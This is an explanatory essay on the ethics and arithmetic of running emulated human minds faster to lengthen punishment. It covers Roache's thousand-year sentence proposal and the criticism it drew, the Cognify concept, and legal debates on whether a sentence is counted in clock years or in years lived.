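# Speeding up digital minds to lengthen punishment or torture

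## What it means to run a mind faster

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether copied from a brain or built from scratch. No copied human mind exists yet, and philosophers dispute whether any digital mind would be conscious. A living brain works at roughly one speed, set by its chemistry, while a program runs as fast as its computer allows. A person copied into software could in principle go through years of thought and feeling in an afternoon. Those years might be spent on research or leisure, but they might also be spent in imprisonment or pain, a possibility that both philosophers and fiction writers have explored.

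### From a brain to a program

The digital mind in most of these discussions is an emulation, or upload, which is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides the work into scanning the brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model.

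The scan would quite possibly destroy the brain. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) describes a version in which technicians turn the brain into a glass-like solid, cut it into thin slices and image them under microscopes, in enough detail to capture every neuron and the synapses where neurons connect. Most experts at the workshop that led to the roadmap thought the images would have to show details as small as 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre).

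Software then traces the wiring through the stack of images, and researchers attach a rule from neuroscience to each part, such as how a type of neuron responds to its inputs or how a type of synapse strengthens or weakens with use. They would need to know how the parts behave and interact, but not how they add up to a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it entirely possible to gain full knowledge of the components without learning how they produce consciousness or intelligence. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds a stage before the scan, in which researchers record the living brain's activity, because a wiring diagram alone leaves much about the neurons' behaviour open.

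A convincing imitation of a person is different from an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, because it has none of the causal mechanisms that produced the diary. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. Running an emulation faster is supposed to make somebody live through more in each minute, whereas running the language model faster only produces more text.

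### Where the speed comes from

Once the model exists, running it means computing one state of the brain after another. Sandberg and Bostrom write this as

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t))

where x(t) is the complete state of the modelled brain at step t, I is whatever input reaches it from outside, and f is the rule that gives the next state. The letter t counts steps. Nothing in f depends on how long the computer takes over each one.

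Suppose each step of a brain emulation simulates a tenth of a millisecond of brain time. A computer that takes a tenth of a millisecond to compute each step runs the emulation at the speed of a living brain. If it takes a thousandth of that time, the emulation runs a thousand times faster, and if it takes a second, the emulation runs ten thousand times slower. Given the same inputs at the same steps, and setting aside random noise in the model, the sequence of states is identical in all three runs. The speed-up factor, k, is the brain time each step simulates divided by the clock time the computer takes to compute it.

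An emulation's speed depends largely on how much computing power the operator will pay for. AI Impacts' blog post *Time flies when robots rule the earth* compares two emulations, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory, because the contents of her brain take up no more room. The economist Robin Hanson, whose *The Age of Em* forecasts a society of emulations, expects cost to stay proportional to speed from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times human speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky reach the same upper figure from physics. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light, so physics allows hardware much faster than the brain. Their argument covers only what is physically possible, and no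 computer today runs a human emulation at any speed.

### The arithmetic

Clock time is time as an ordinary clock beside the computer measures it. Subjective time is the amount of mental life that a mind goes through. For an emulation,

subjective time = k × clock time

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, state the same relation, and add that running a computation in half the time generates the same quantity and quality of experience. That is a substantive claim about consciousness, and not everyone accepts what people infer from it about good and bad lives. As bookkeeping, though, the formula is simple enough:

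| Speed-up factor k | One clock second holds | One clock day holds | 1,000 subjective years take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10 days | 100 years |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | about 2.7 years | 1 year |
| 1,000,000 | about 11.6 days | about 2,700 years | about 8.8 hours |

The 17 minutes are 1,000 seconds. The 8.8 hours come from dividing the 8.77 million hours in a thousand years by a million. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give eight and a half hours for the same case, which differs only because of rounding. The philosopher Rebecca Roache later made the case notorious by asking about a criminal who serves a thousand years in a working day.

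An operator who raises k can either run a fixed amount of subjective time in less clock time or fit more subjective time into a fixed amount of clock time. The same run of the same program may be described as a ten-year sentence served in a weekend or as a weekend in custody that lasts ten subjective years. People who propose the shortened sentence are using the ten years as their baseline, while people who fear the lengthened custody are using the weekend.

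### What the fast mind would see

Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate a speed-up of 1,000 with a coffee mug dropped in the physical world. An emulation watching through a camera has time to finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails while the mug sinks to the floor. This is roughly right. A mug that falls from a table 75 centimetres high lands after about 0.39 seconds, which is six and a half minutes for the emulation. After the first subjective minute, the mug has dropped less than two centimetres. The emulation would need a high-speed camera, because an ordinary one takes 30 pictures a second and would give it a new still only about every 33 seconds. At a speed-up of a million, the fall lasts four and a half days for the emulation.

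Conversation with humans would slow down in the same way. A sentence that takes a human visitor three seconds to speak would last 50 minutes for the thousandfold emulation and roughly five weeks for the millionfold one. A mind at such speeds could have practical conversations only with other minds that run about as fast.

If the emulation is in a virtual room and the same computer speeds up both equally, a virtual mug still seems to fall in the usual 0.39 seconds, and the clock on the virtual wall still ticks once per subjective second. A mind can detect a change in its own speed only by comparing itself with something that has not changed, and the room contains nothing like that. The emulation would need information from outside the room to learn that k was 1,000 and not 1.

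In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. People then use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times on hardware set to different speeds. One run finishes in under an hour and another takes decades. If such simulations are conscious, which Mogensen grants for the sake of argument, all of these lives feel exactly alike from the inside. Mogensen goes on to dispute a moral conclusion that many people draw from the story, but the objection does not depend on the fast Simone feeling rushed or the slow one feeling that life drags.

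### Speed, feeling and belief

Running an emulation faster gives it more mental life per hour of clock time, but doesn't necessarily make time feel slow to it, the way an hour can drag for a person. These are easy to confuse because writers use "subjective" for both the amount of mental life and the way time feels.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the example of stimulant drugs to distinguish experiencing more subjective time from having the impression that more time has passed. A person on cocaine may have racing thoughts and feel that more time has passed than really has, but their neurons are probably computing at about their normal speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that the brain is more likely flickering from thought to thought, spending less subjective time on each of a larger number of thoughts, so the total subjective time does not increase. In an emulation at k = 1,000 the total does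 increase, because every process in the modelled brain, including perception, memory and whatever produces boredom, runs a thousand times faster.

Fear can have a similar effect to the drug. Mogensen cites a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour. The few seconds before the car stopped seemed to the student like five minutes. A watch in the car would have shown only those few seconds, whereas a watch in the emulation's virtual room would show 17 minutes for each second outside, and the emulation could do 17 minutes' worth of sums in that time. Checking the watch is therefore a fairly good way to tell a faster mind from one to which time feels slow.

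Felt duration, which is how long an experience consciously feels while it is happening, also differs from judged duration, which is how long someone believes it lasted. Mogensen gives the example of a person who is in pain for six minutes but is convinced before, during and ever after that it never lasts more than five. Despite that belief, the person still suffers for the full six minutes.

Clock time, subjective time, felt duration and judged duration can all vary at once. For example, an emulation might spend one clock second in a bare virtual cell at k = 1,000, which gives it about 17 minutes of subjective time. Boredom makes the wait drag, so the felt duration is long even for 17 minutes. Asked afterwards, the emulation guesses that it waited 25 minutes, which is its judged duration. An operator who wanted to lengthen the ordeal could raise k, alter the emulation's mood so that time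 dragged more, or plant a false memory of a longer wait, but of these only raising k would add to the subjective time it has to live through.

### Would anyone be there, and who?

These calculations describe computation, and they bear on punishment or suffering only if an emulation would be conscious. For some purposes, it must also be the same person as the original, or at least a person. Sandberg and Bostrom treated these questions separately from the engineering. They set different standards for a program that behaves like a particular person, one that has experiences, and one that continues the original person's life. They left the last two largely unexamined because they considered them too poorly understood.

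The main dispute about consciousness is between what Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls biological and functionalist theories. Biological theories hold that only living tissue can be conscious, while functionalist theories hold that consciousness depends on the pattern of causes and effects, so correctly organised silicon would be conscious too. Chalmers leans towards functionalism and argues for it by imagining that someone replaces a patient's neurons one at a time with parts that do exactly the same job, so the patient's behaviour never changes. If consciousness nevertheless disappeared, it would have to either vanish all at once when a single tiny part was replaced or fade away while the patient sincerely reported that everything was normal. Both are hard to believe, so Chalmers concludes that consciousness most plausibly stays.

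The doubter can answer that some things do not survive a change of material. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, as Chalmers concedes, and perhaps pain is like wetness. Observation would not settle the matter, since a faithful emulation would beg for release in the original's own words whether or not it was conscious, and no instrument detects consciousness. If the biological theorists are right, a thousand-year sentence run on a computer would punish no one, because no one would experience it.

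Identity is a separate problem, because a copy could be fully conscious and still be somebody else. Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves the original unharmed, so that there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave, with the same friends and belongings, and that DigiDave is a copy. But then it is hard to see why destroying the original should turn DigiDave into Dave. One reply is that a person survives as whatever later being continues them most closely, which is BioDave if he lives and DigiDave if he does not. A drawback is that whether DigiDave is Dave then depends on what happened to a different body. Chalmers is inclined to think that uploading would be survival but would hesitate before trying it. Philosophers are split, with more of them inclined to call it death.

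The doubt about whether a digital copy is the same person as the original matters most for punishment. If DigiDave is a new person, a court that sends him to a virtual prison for Dave's crime is punishing someone who remembers the crime but didn't commit it. Identity hardly matters for pain, as long as the copy can feel it.

Speeding up minds to prolong their ordeals therefore raises two separate questions. One is whether anyone may punish a criminal this way, and what a sentence would then mean. The other is whether running a suffering mind a thousand times faster causes a thousand times as much suffering, and whether it is a thousand times as wrong.

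## The proposal to serve a thousand-year sentence in a day

In August 2013 a British court sentenced Magdelena Luczak and Mariusz Krezolek to life in prison, with a minimum of thirty years, for murdering Luczak's four-year-old son, Daniel Pelka, in Coventry the year before. The couple had starved and beaten him for months. They held him under water until he lost consciousness, force-fed him salt when he asked for a drink, and locked him in a tiny room that contained only a mattress.

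Rebecca Roache, then a philosopher at Oxford, wrote about the case the same day in *Enhanced punishment*, a post on the university's Practical Ethics blog. She called the sentence "almost laughably inadequate". By law the couple would get clean cells, food, exercise, medical treatment and a complaints procedure, none of which they had allowed Daniel. Roache did not want to bring back the death penalty. She assumed that this was a case for retribution, which means punishing offenders because they deserve it, whatever good or harm follows. She asked whether technology could make such punishment more severe without drastic changes to the legal system.

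### Four ways to make a sentence harsher

The simplest suggestion was to extend prisoners' lives. If medicine could halt ageing, a life sentence might last several hundred years. Roache also suggested replacing guards with robots. She argued that prisons have to keep inmates fairly content so that human staff can manage them safely, and that robots would remove that constraint.

Another idea was to make time seem to pass more slowly. Roache cited findings that this happens when people are frightened, look at an emotional face, take certain drugs or have a drop in body temperature. Prison designers could use this research to make the worst offenders' sentences feel as slow and monotonous as possible. The following year, in an Aeon interview that Gizmodo partly reprinted, Roache imagined a pill that would make someone feel they were serving a thousand years. She had found no prison that had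 tried to slow prisoners' sense of time, although interrogators sometimes use constant or fluctuating light so that people cannot tell what time of day it is. Such a pill might make a sentence feel longer, but the prisoner would not live through any more subjective time.

Running an uploaded mind faster would give it more subjective time. Roache took the figure of a thousand years in eight and a half hours from an unpublished 2010 manuscript by Bostrom, and imagined an uploaded criminal spending those years at hard labour, followed by a few hours of treatment and rehabilitation. At a million times normal speed, an hour is about 114 subjective years, so three hours would allow more than three centuries of therapy, though only a therapist running at a similar speed could give it. By sunset the offender would return to a biological body, if technology allowed it, or go into exile in a simulated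 world.

Roache expected this to cost taxpayers much less than keeping a body alive in a cell for a thousand years. The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment*, a later interview with Roache, puts the cost of a prison place at more than £30,000 a year. At that rate, a thousand years in an ordinary prison would cost more than £30 million.

Roache seriously doubted that uploading could ever be a workable punishment, because she did not expect philosophers to settle well enough whether an upload is the original person or only a copy. A court that mistook a copy for the original might execute the murderer and punish an innocent copy.

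### From proportionality to the millennium

One commenter soon pointed out that thirty years was the minimum, after which the couple would become eligible for parole but might not get it. Roache also conceded that a more severe sentence was available, a whole-life order, which rules out parole. This weakens the example, since the gap between the crime and the punishment was partly due to the judge's choice of sentence rather than a limit in the law.

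The post did not set out its argument clearly, as Roache later admitted. The clearest version is in an interview from April 2014, Roache's *More cyborg justice*, and runs roughly like this:

1. Punishment should be proportional, that is, as severe as the crime was serious.
2. For the cruellest crimes, the most severe punishment that counts as humane is still not severe enough to be proportional.
3. Technology might make punishments more severe without making them inhumane.
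4. So a pure retributivist, for whom giving offenders what they deserve is the only purpose of punishment, seems committed to endorsing that technology.

To support the second step, Roache asks whether people would choose thirty years in prison or what happened to Daniel, and she suspects that nobody would choose Daniel's fate. Long sentences may partly be an attempt to convert short, intense suffering into longer, milder suffering. If the conversion worked, people would be torn, and perhaps half would choose each fate. Replacing the thirty years with a whole-life order would probably not change many answers, so the legal correction does not undermine this part of the argument.

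The choice test is good evidence that the punishment is less bad to undergo than the crime was. Whether it should be equally bad depends on what proportionality requires. A weaker requirement is that worse crimes receive worse punishments. Courts already meet it when they give child murderers longer sentences than burglars, and this doesn't require matching anyone's suffering.

Only the third step needs the technology. Replying to a comment on the original post, Roache described a "humanity gap" between the harshest current sentences and the point where treatment becomes inhumane. A thousand years of hard labour falls within this gap only if length alone cannot make a sentence inhumane. Even if each day were no worse than a day in a decently run prison today, the sentence as a whole might still be inhumane.

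The conclusion also may not follow. Lichtenberg argues in *Against Life Without Parole* that even if retributivism is sound, it does not entail locking people up until they die. A thousand-year sentence would be harder still to derive from it. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, points out that retributive blame is only apt when it falls on the wrongdoer, and that someone who has lived for an extremely long time may have little psychological connection with whoever committed the crime. The essay is about extended lifespans, but subjective centuries raise the same difficulty. If nothing of the murderer's character and few of the memories remain in year 600, there is a retributive reason to end the sentence.

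### Roache's later position

The Aeon interview appeared in March 2014, and newspapers and blogs quickly picked it up. The Daily Mail described Roache as a scientist, and people online accused her of wanting to torture prisoners. Roache answered in *The future of punishment* that she endorsed none of these methods and was examining the questions they raise. She said she was not a pure retributivist, though she was open to the idea that retribution matters. She added that science fiction writers had described similar punishments, including sped-up virtual sentences in a Star Trek episode, and nobody thought the writers were evil.

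Roache did not want to give up the idea of desert altogether. In the April interview she argued that a system concerned only with preventing crime might frame innocent people to deter others, or pre-emptively imprison maltreated children who carry a gene variant linked to antisocial behaviour. In her view, these policies are abhorrent because people who have done nothing wrong deserve to be left alone.

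She also became less sure that the technologies would make punishment harsher. Many American prisoners on death row appeal to have their sentences changed to life imprisonment, which suggests that they would prefer a long life in prison to a short one. So a prisoner whose life the state extends by centuries may be getting something they want. Roache's point was only that it is hard to tell in advance whether a change in punishment will make it harsher or more lenient, though some readers thought she was rejecting extended life sentences as too lenient.

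Roache also had trouble with the word "humane", suspecting that much of what people mean by it is "familiar". She found it "quite horrifying" that the present system can imprison someone very young for the rest of their life. She thought that if technology could achieve the aims of punishment humanely and in a short time, that would be better than taking decades of a person's life. This is nearly the opposite of what the 2013 post appeared to recommend, although the same technology might be used for both.

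### Old cruelties and the humanity gap

David Wallace, in a comment under the original post, pointed out that nobody needs new technology to make prison worse. Whips, racks and starvation diets are "well-developed and mature technologies". Britain does not use them because people there think it wrong for the state to inflict so much suffering on anyone, even someone who has inflicted as much on others. So the country has already rejected the idea that a punishment must match the suffering the crime caused. People who still hold that idea could act on it with the old methods, so the new technology is irrelevant to the dispute.

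Roache replied that she wanted neither torture nor an eye for an eye. She assumed that the most severe sentences could be made more unpleasant without immediately becoming torture, and said she would not advocate using any of her techniques that turned out, on reflection, to be inhumane.

That reply is consistent, but it concedes a lot. Filling the humanity gap would make sentences somewhat harsher, but nothing suggests it would make them nearly as bad as what Daniel went through. Retributivists must either accept a humane limit and let the worst crimes go under-punished, with or without computers, or demand full parity and reject the limit. Wallace's objection is strongest against the hope that technology could spare them this choice.

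### A gift or a torture

Owen Schaefer, another commenter, argued that extra centuries might benefit the people the state means to punish. Most criminals seem to prefer life in prison to death, since they fight execution hard and most of those serving life are not constantly trying to kill themselves. (There are exceptions, and The Long and Short reports that Luczak later killed herself in prison.) The state could make the added years so unpleasant that they were not worth living, but Schaefer thought that would be psychological torture. A state willing to do that could already use isolation and beatings, which would probably be much cheaper.

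Schaefer thought life extension was the clearest case of an accidental benefit, and that uploading was more plausibly a punishment because the operator can control what the prisoner experiences. But a murderer who returns to a body the same day has lost only one day of biological life, whereas thirty years in a cell uses up much of what most people have left. If the virtual years were even slightly worth living, the murderer would have gained a thousand years of life and still have most of an ordinary lifespan to enjoy.

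Roache agreed that the state should not make prisoners' lives not worth living, since the law ought to achieve its aims without sinking to the level of child abusers. She thought, however, that for such criminals life in prison should not be significantly better than death, and she admitted that it would be difficult to hit this narrow range. Anders Sandberg, the co-author of the roadmap on brain emulation and a collaborator of Roache's, doubted in the same comments that any court could be so precise, because how bad prison is depends so much on the prisoner's state of mind. A long sentence makes the problem worse, because a slight misjudgment of how bad a day in the virtual prison is would be repeated 365,000 times over a thousand years.

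### Locked in with one's thoughts

Luke Davies replied to Roache in 2014 on the same blog, Practical Ethics, in *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*. He worried most about the time-slowing pill. If it worked by speeding up a prisoner's mental processes, words, meals and daylight would arrive far too slowly to occupy the mind, and the prisoner would be alone with their thoughts for as long as the drug lasted. Davies found it hard to see how this could be anything other than psychological torture.

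An uploaded prisoner need not be in that position, because the operator can speed up the virtual world along with its inhabitants, as the computer scientist Marcus Hutter describes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). The prisoner could then have work, books, weather and company at a normal pace, so any isolation would be the operator's choice rather than an effect of speed.

Contact with people outside would still be impossible. At a million times human speed, an hour's wait for a lawyer's letter would last more than a century for the prisoner. A wrongly convicted prisoner would serve the whole thousand years before anyone could finish drafting an appeal.

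Davies also objected to hard labour for uploaded prisoners. It could not injure a body, but he expected it to cause psychological damage severe enough to justify a ban. He also predicted that far more prisoners would try to kill themselves if the state extended their lives to keep them in prison. Sandberg answered that this was largely an empirical matter, and that people adapt to bad circumstances better than others expect. Davies agreed that he would change his mind if he was wrong about how people would take such sentences. Nobody can test this on emulations yet, and evidence about ordinary prisoners covers decades at most.

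### What the suffering is for

Sandberg's scepticism extended beyond the techniques to the reasons for punishing. In a comment on Davies's post, he said that he had never really understood fairness, and that he found rehabilitation and incapacitation (keeping an offender away from possible victims to prevent crimes) far more plausible reasons to punish. He wrote that neither benefits from added suffering.

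Speeding up a sentence undermines incapacitation, which protects the public only for the clock time an offender is confined. An offender who begins a thousand-year sentence in the morning and is released that evening has been kept away from the public for less than a day.

More subjective time might help rehabilitation, and Sandberg granted that centuries of good influence could reform a few very hard cases. But that supports only the hours of treatment at the end of Roache's imagined day, not the thousand years of hard labour before them. A retributivist can reply that deserved suffering is worth imposing even if nobody gains from it. That is a disagreement about the purpose of punishment, which facts about uploads cannot settle.

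Other critics were more worried about who would end up in these prisons. Fight Aging!'s *And Now For Something Reprehensible* (2013), a post on a blog that campaigns for longer lives, warned that methods created for the worst offenders soon reach everyone who lacks the power or influence to avoid them. The post gives little evidence for this prediction. Still, speeding up prisoners would remove cost as a restraint on long sentences, because a government that pays by the computing hour has little financial reason to stop at ten years.

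### Speculation or advocacy

Ari Schulman, writing in The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, objected that Roache and her Oxford colleagues kept giving all the arguments for some terrible use of biotechnology and almost none against it, made it sound technically straightforward, and then claimed to be neutral. He accepted that people should discuss dangerous technologies in advance, but he thought that discussions like theirs draw so much attention to one path that people forget they could take another.

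Roache replied under the article that she was not a transhumanist and that exploring an idea is different from endorsing it. She had argued in print in 2008 that ethicists should assess technologies before they arrive. Schulman still called the discussion highly slanted and misleading about how slanted it was.

Schulman is mostly right about the 2013 post. Apart from Roache's doubts about personal identity, its only real reservation is a remark near the end that what counts as humane is debatable, and she edited that paragraph after Schaefer had commented. She later told a reader that the post was much more emotional than her usual work, and that she would have been more careful to distinguish raising an idea from endorsing it if she had known how many people would read it. Schulman's charge is harder to sustain against the 2014 pieces, in which Roache sets out the retributivist's problem,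 says she does not share the pure retributivist's view, and also questions ordinary imprisonment.

Such a story is useful even if nobody should act on it, because it removes the practical objections to a thousand-year sentence. In real life, prisoners die, cells are expensive, and a long term uses up the only life a person has. None of this applies to Roache's imagined upload, so anyone who still objects must be objecting to the thousand years themselves. They have learned either that desert is not all they care about or that they do not think anyone deserves that much. The story can be used to test what a theory of punishment implies, but not to show that the theory is true. It also cannot show that uploading would work, which is assumed, or that a mind would find the thousand years as terrible as they sound, which is left to the reader's imagination.

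### Cyborg justice and Cognify

Roache, Sandberg and Hannah Maslen planned to develop these ideas in a paper called "Cyborg justice: punishment in the age of transformative technology". They presented the work at a meeting of Oxford's Uehiro Centre. *Lifespan Enhancement and Punishment*, a commentary on the talk published by Practical Ethics, discusses their suggestion that withholding life extension from prisoners might one day be like denying them medical care. The three researchers also asked whether a prison could surgically remove a phone implanted under an inmate's skin. Sandberg said that in the paper they only toyed with the idea of deliberately making prison worse, which seemed hard to justify.

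The paper was still unfinished when The Long and Short interviewed Roache at Royal Holloway, where she had since moved. "Really it's a book," she said. The Next Web republished the interview in May 2018.

In June 2024, a short film by Hashem Al-Ghaili, a molecular biologist and filmmaker, brought the idea of serving decades in minutes to a new audience. The film describes an imaginary prison called Cognify. As Murray (2024) reported for the news agency SWNS, a convicted person would choose between ten years in a cell and a treatment lasting a few minutes. A machine would scan the prisoner's brain and implant artificial memories, generated by an AI system to suit the crime. A violent offender might remember the attack from the victim's side, including the pain, or might experience the grief of the victim's family. Al-Ghaili presents this as rehabilitation that would also save money.

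Cognify is closer to another of Roache's ideas than to the thousand-year upload. In the April 2014 interview, she imagined a drug that would make criminals feel intense empathy for the victim and remorse for the crime, without requiring them to live through extra years. The experience would be unpleasant enough to satisfy retributivists, and offenders might choose between the drug and a long prison term.

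The film is less clear about this. According to the transcript on Dailymotion, its narrator promises both that the machine will implant memories and that time will pass differently in the prisoner's mind, so that years of experience take a few minutes. These are different effects, since an implanted memory of ten years in prison changes only how long the prisoner judges the sentence to have lasted.

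Experiencing a decade in five minutes would take a speed-up of about a million, but Cognify is meant for living brains, which are limited by how fast neurons fire. Even the fastest neurons, firing 1,000 times a second, could fire only 300,000 times in five minutes, or about once for every 17 minutes of the decade. No brain could produce ten years of ordinary experience that way. Implanting memories of a decade does not contradict what is known about neurons, but it is still far off. Jones (2024), in *Scientist teases virtual prison where individuals can serve decades*, mentions that researchers have implanted false memories in mice, which is a long way from implanting a detailed stretch of human life. Al-Ghaili thought Cognify could be ready in less than a decade if developers could overcome the ethical restrictions on testing it. He acknowledged worries about consent and the authenticity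 of the self, but said that he fully endorsed its existence.

The concept was still circulating in August 2025, when The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, published an explainer on it. Faccini (2026) gives a detailed philosophical reply in *AI in prison and restorative justice*, comparing Cognify with restorative justice, in which offenders and victims meet, tell their stories and try to repair some of the harm. He argues that an implanted memory may produce remorse, but the repentance is then no longer the offender's own. Altering memories also leaves offenders less able to tell their victims truthfully what they did and why. Faccini fears something close to forced re-education, and notes that prisoners may feel pressured to take part. He would still allow voluntary programmes a small role, such as preparing prisoners to meet their victims.

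Faccini disagrees most deeply with Cognify over the idea that technology can change people without the time and encounters through which they normally change. A sped-up upload would have plenty of time, and any remorse the prisoner felt in the four-hundredth year might well be their own. But the prisoner would be running far too fast to talk with the victim's family.

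## Whether a sentence should be counted in clock years or in years lived

Courts don't have to specify whether a prison sentence is in clock years or subjective years, because prisoners, guards and the public all live through time at the same rate. Bostrom and Yudkowsky pointed out that this would not hold for uploads. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed and sentenced to four years would live through 4,000 years in prison if the court meant clock years, but would be free in about 35 hours if it meant subjective years.

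If sentences are counted in clock years, two uploads who commit the same crime can experience very different punishments just because their hardware differs. During four clock years in custody, an upload running at human speed lives through four years, while one running a thousand times faster lives through 4,000. A clock rule would also let whoever controls the computer decide how much prison time the prisoner experiences. An operator who was friends with the prisoner could run the upload at a thousandth of human speed, so that it experienced only 35 hours during a four-year term.

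Counting a sentence in subjective years avoids both problems, but a sped-up burglar who went to prison on Friday evening would be out by Sunday morning, which might not give the victim time to change the locks.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose, but don't argue for, the principle that when the duration of an experience matters in itself, its subjective duration is what counts. Even if that is true, it settles the four-year case only if a prison term matters because of how long the prisoner experiences it, and much of what prison takes away doesn't depend on that.

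### What runs on which clock

Some of the losses run on the prisoner's time and others on the time of the people outside. If those people live at human speed and the prisoner runs at k = 1,000, the two readings of a four-year sentence come out like this:

| Effect of the sentence | Four clock years | Four subjective years |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom, fear and confinement | 4,000 years | 4 years |
| The prisoner's separation from a daughter | 4,000 years | 4 years |
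| The daughter's separation from the prisoner | 4 years | 35 hours |
| Absence from a job and a changing world | 4 years | 35 hours |
| Protection of the public | 4 years | 35 hours |

The puzzle arises only when a prisoner and the rest of society run at different speeds. If the daughter, the employer and the possible victims were also emulations running at k = 1,000, every row would follow subjective time.

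Separation has two rows in the table because the prisoner and the people outside each live through it at their own rate. It may also be the part of prison that gets worse with time. *The Subjective Experience of Punishment*, by the law professor Kolber (2009), cites a study of British prisoners who generally adjusted to long terms but found the loss of outside relationships increasingly hard to deal with.

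An operator could impose the clock-time losses alone by pausing the program for four years. The upload would experience nothing, then wake to find its daughter four years older and its job gone. Kolber argues that in a similar case, when a prisoner falls into a coma, confinement does not punish him in the retributive sense while the coma lasts. He says the same of a man under house arrest who happens to stay in all week and never learns there was a guard at the door. If Kolber is right, clock years alone do not make a retributive punishment, although the paused upload might suffer a good deal after waking.

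The prisoner's usual speed also matters. Kolber measures severity by comparing an offender's life under punishment with the life they would otherwise have had. An upload that always runs at 1,000 times human speed loses 4,000 years of free life in four clock years. If an upload normally runs at human speed and the prison speeds it up to the same rate, it loses only four years of free life, and the prison adds another 3,996 years in a cell. Both uploads serve 4,000 years, but the first loses a thousand times as much free life.

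### Whether severity means suffering

Proportionality requires a way to tell how severe a sentence is. Kolber imagines two offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit the same crime and spend four years in identical prisons. Sensitive lives in constant fear and distress, while Insensitive finds prison merely difficult and unpleasant. Kolber thinks their punishments are the same in name only.

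His main argument is that nobody should knowingly cause serious distress without a justification, so a theory that ignores prisoners' distress cannot justify everything the state does to them. He gives the example of a warden who adds something to the prison's water that makes the inmates more anxious. Their cells and release dates stay the same, but the warden's action clearly needs a justification. The same would be true of the warden's inaction if the water had been contaminated by accident and the warden knew but declined to close a valve. An operator who quietly raised k from 1 to 1,000 would be in much the same position, since the sentence would still be four years by the clock.

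In *Retributivists Need Not and Should Not Endorse the Subjectivist Account of Punishment*, Simons (2009) argues that retributivists should reject this account. Gray (2010) gives a longer defence of the objective view in *Punishment as Suffering*. For Gray, punishment is what the court deliberately imposes, and the suffering that comes with it is incidental, though prisons should still keep it low. He argues that objectivists are in the best position to condemn rape and sadism in prisons, because they can say that these are no part of the punishment. He could condemn the operator in the same way if the court had meant four lived years, but whether it meant that is in dispute.

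An objective measure of punishment can count lived years instead of clock years. An emulation's subjective time is not subjective in Kolber's sense, because the prison's computer can count it and the count is the same whether the prisoner is terrified or calm. An objectivist who measures punishment by lost liberty has good reason to count lived years, at least for an upload that would have run just as fast outside prison. So Kolber and Gray could agree that 4,000 lived years are a harsher sentence than four. They would still disagree about two uploads that each serve four lived years, one in dread and the other in mild discomfort.

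If severity is suffering, proportionality seems to require shorter terms for people who suffer more in prison, including rich people used to comfort. Kolber offers this as a reason to doubt proportional retributivism. Gray takes it as a reason to deny that punishment is suffering, which avoids the problem. Emulations would make the problem worse for views that equate severity with suffering, because an emulation might have its mind edited before trial to make it dread small rooms, and then ask for a shorter sentence.

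Kolber also imagines a law that fixes punishments in units of unpleasantness. Arson carries 500 units, which Sensitive might serve in two years and Insensitive in three. A court applying such a law to uploads would ignore clock time, except where prisoners minded what they had missed outside. Kolber takes no position on whether 500 units in a short, intense term are equivalent to 500 in a longer, milder one. The argument that a long sentence can match a short, terrible crime depends on some such equivalence between intensity and duration.

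### Getting used to prison

If severity does depend on experience, doubling a sentence may not double its severity. Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur (2010), in *Retribution and the Experience of Punishment*, draw on psychological evidence that people are miserable when they first enter prison and then recover much of their earlier well-being. Because most of the misery comes early, a second year in prison adds much less to a sentence's severity than people assume. The public seems to make the mistake of thinking that severity rises faster than sentence length. Kolber cites a survey in which one group rated ten years in prison as thirty times as severe as one year.

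A made-up example shows what adaptation would do to a sped-up sentence. Suppose that a prisoner's misery starts at 10 units a month and falls towards a floor of 1, with a rate after t months of 1 + 9e^(−t/6). The total after T months is then

T + 54 × (1 − e^(−T/6))

The first year contains about 59 units and the second adds only 18. Four years total 102 units, and 4,000 years about 48,000. Because of adaptation, the longer sentence is only 471 times as bad as the shorter one, though it is 1,000 times as long. If misery fades to zero, the total never passes 60 units, and 4,000 years are hardly worse than four.

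Even very slight suffering adds up over 4,000 years, so how much remains after a prisoner adapts matters far more than how quickly they adapt. Studies of human prisoners provide little evidence of how much would remain after a millennium. Some hardships would probably still cause suffering, since Gray's summary of the research lists things people don't get used to, including chronic headaches, the death of a spouse and continued unemployment.

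Bronsteen and colleagues conclude that anyone who values proportionality must either find punishments that resist adaptation or reconsider proportionality. The first option would be easy with emulations, because an operator could restore the prisoner every month from a copy made on the first day, so that the prisoner experienced each month as the first. Under the made-up numbers, four years of first months would total 446 units, more than four times the ordinary total, without any speed-up. Each restoration would also erase anything the prisoner had come to understand about the crime, which should trouble retributivists who punish to convey a message.

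### Condemning the crime in public

Markel and Flanders (2010), who are retributivists, accept in *Bentham on Stilts* that prisoners experience the same sentence differently, but deny that this is critically relevant to how a liberal democracy should punish. According to Bronsteen and colleagues, they reason that punishment communicates condemnation, and that a reasonable person understands that doubling a sentence expresses much more condemnation, even if the second half adds little misery. Bronsteen and colleagues reply that years in prison express condemnation only because people believe those years are unpleasant, and that a good theory of punishment cannot rest on a false belief.

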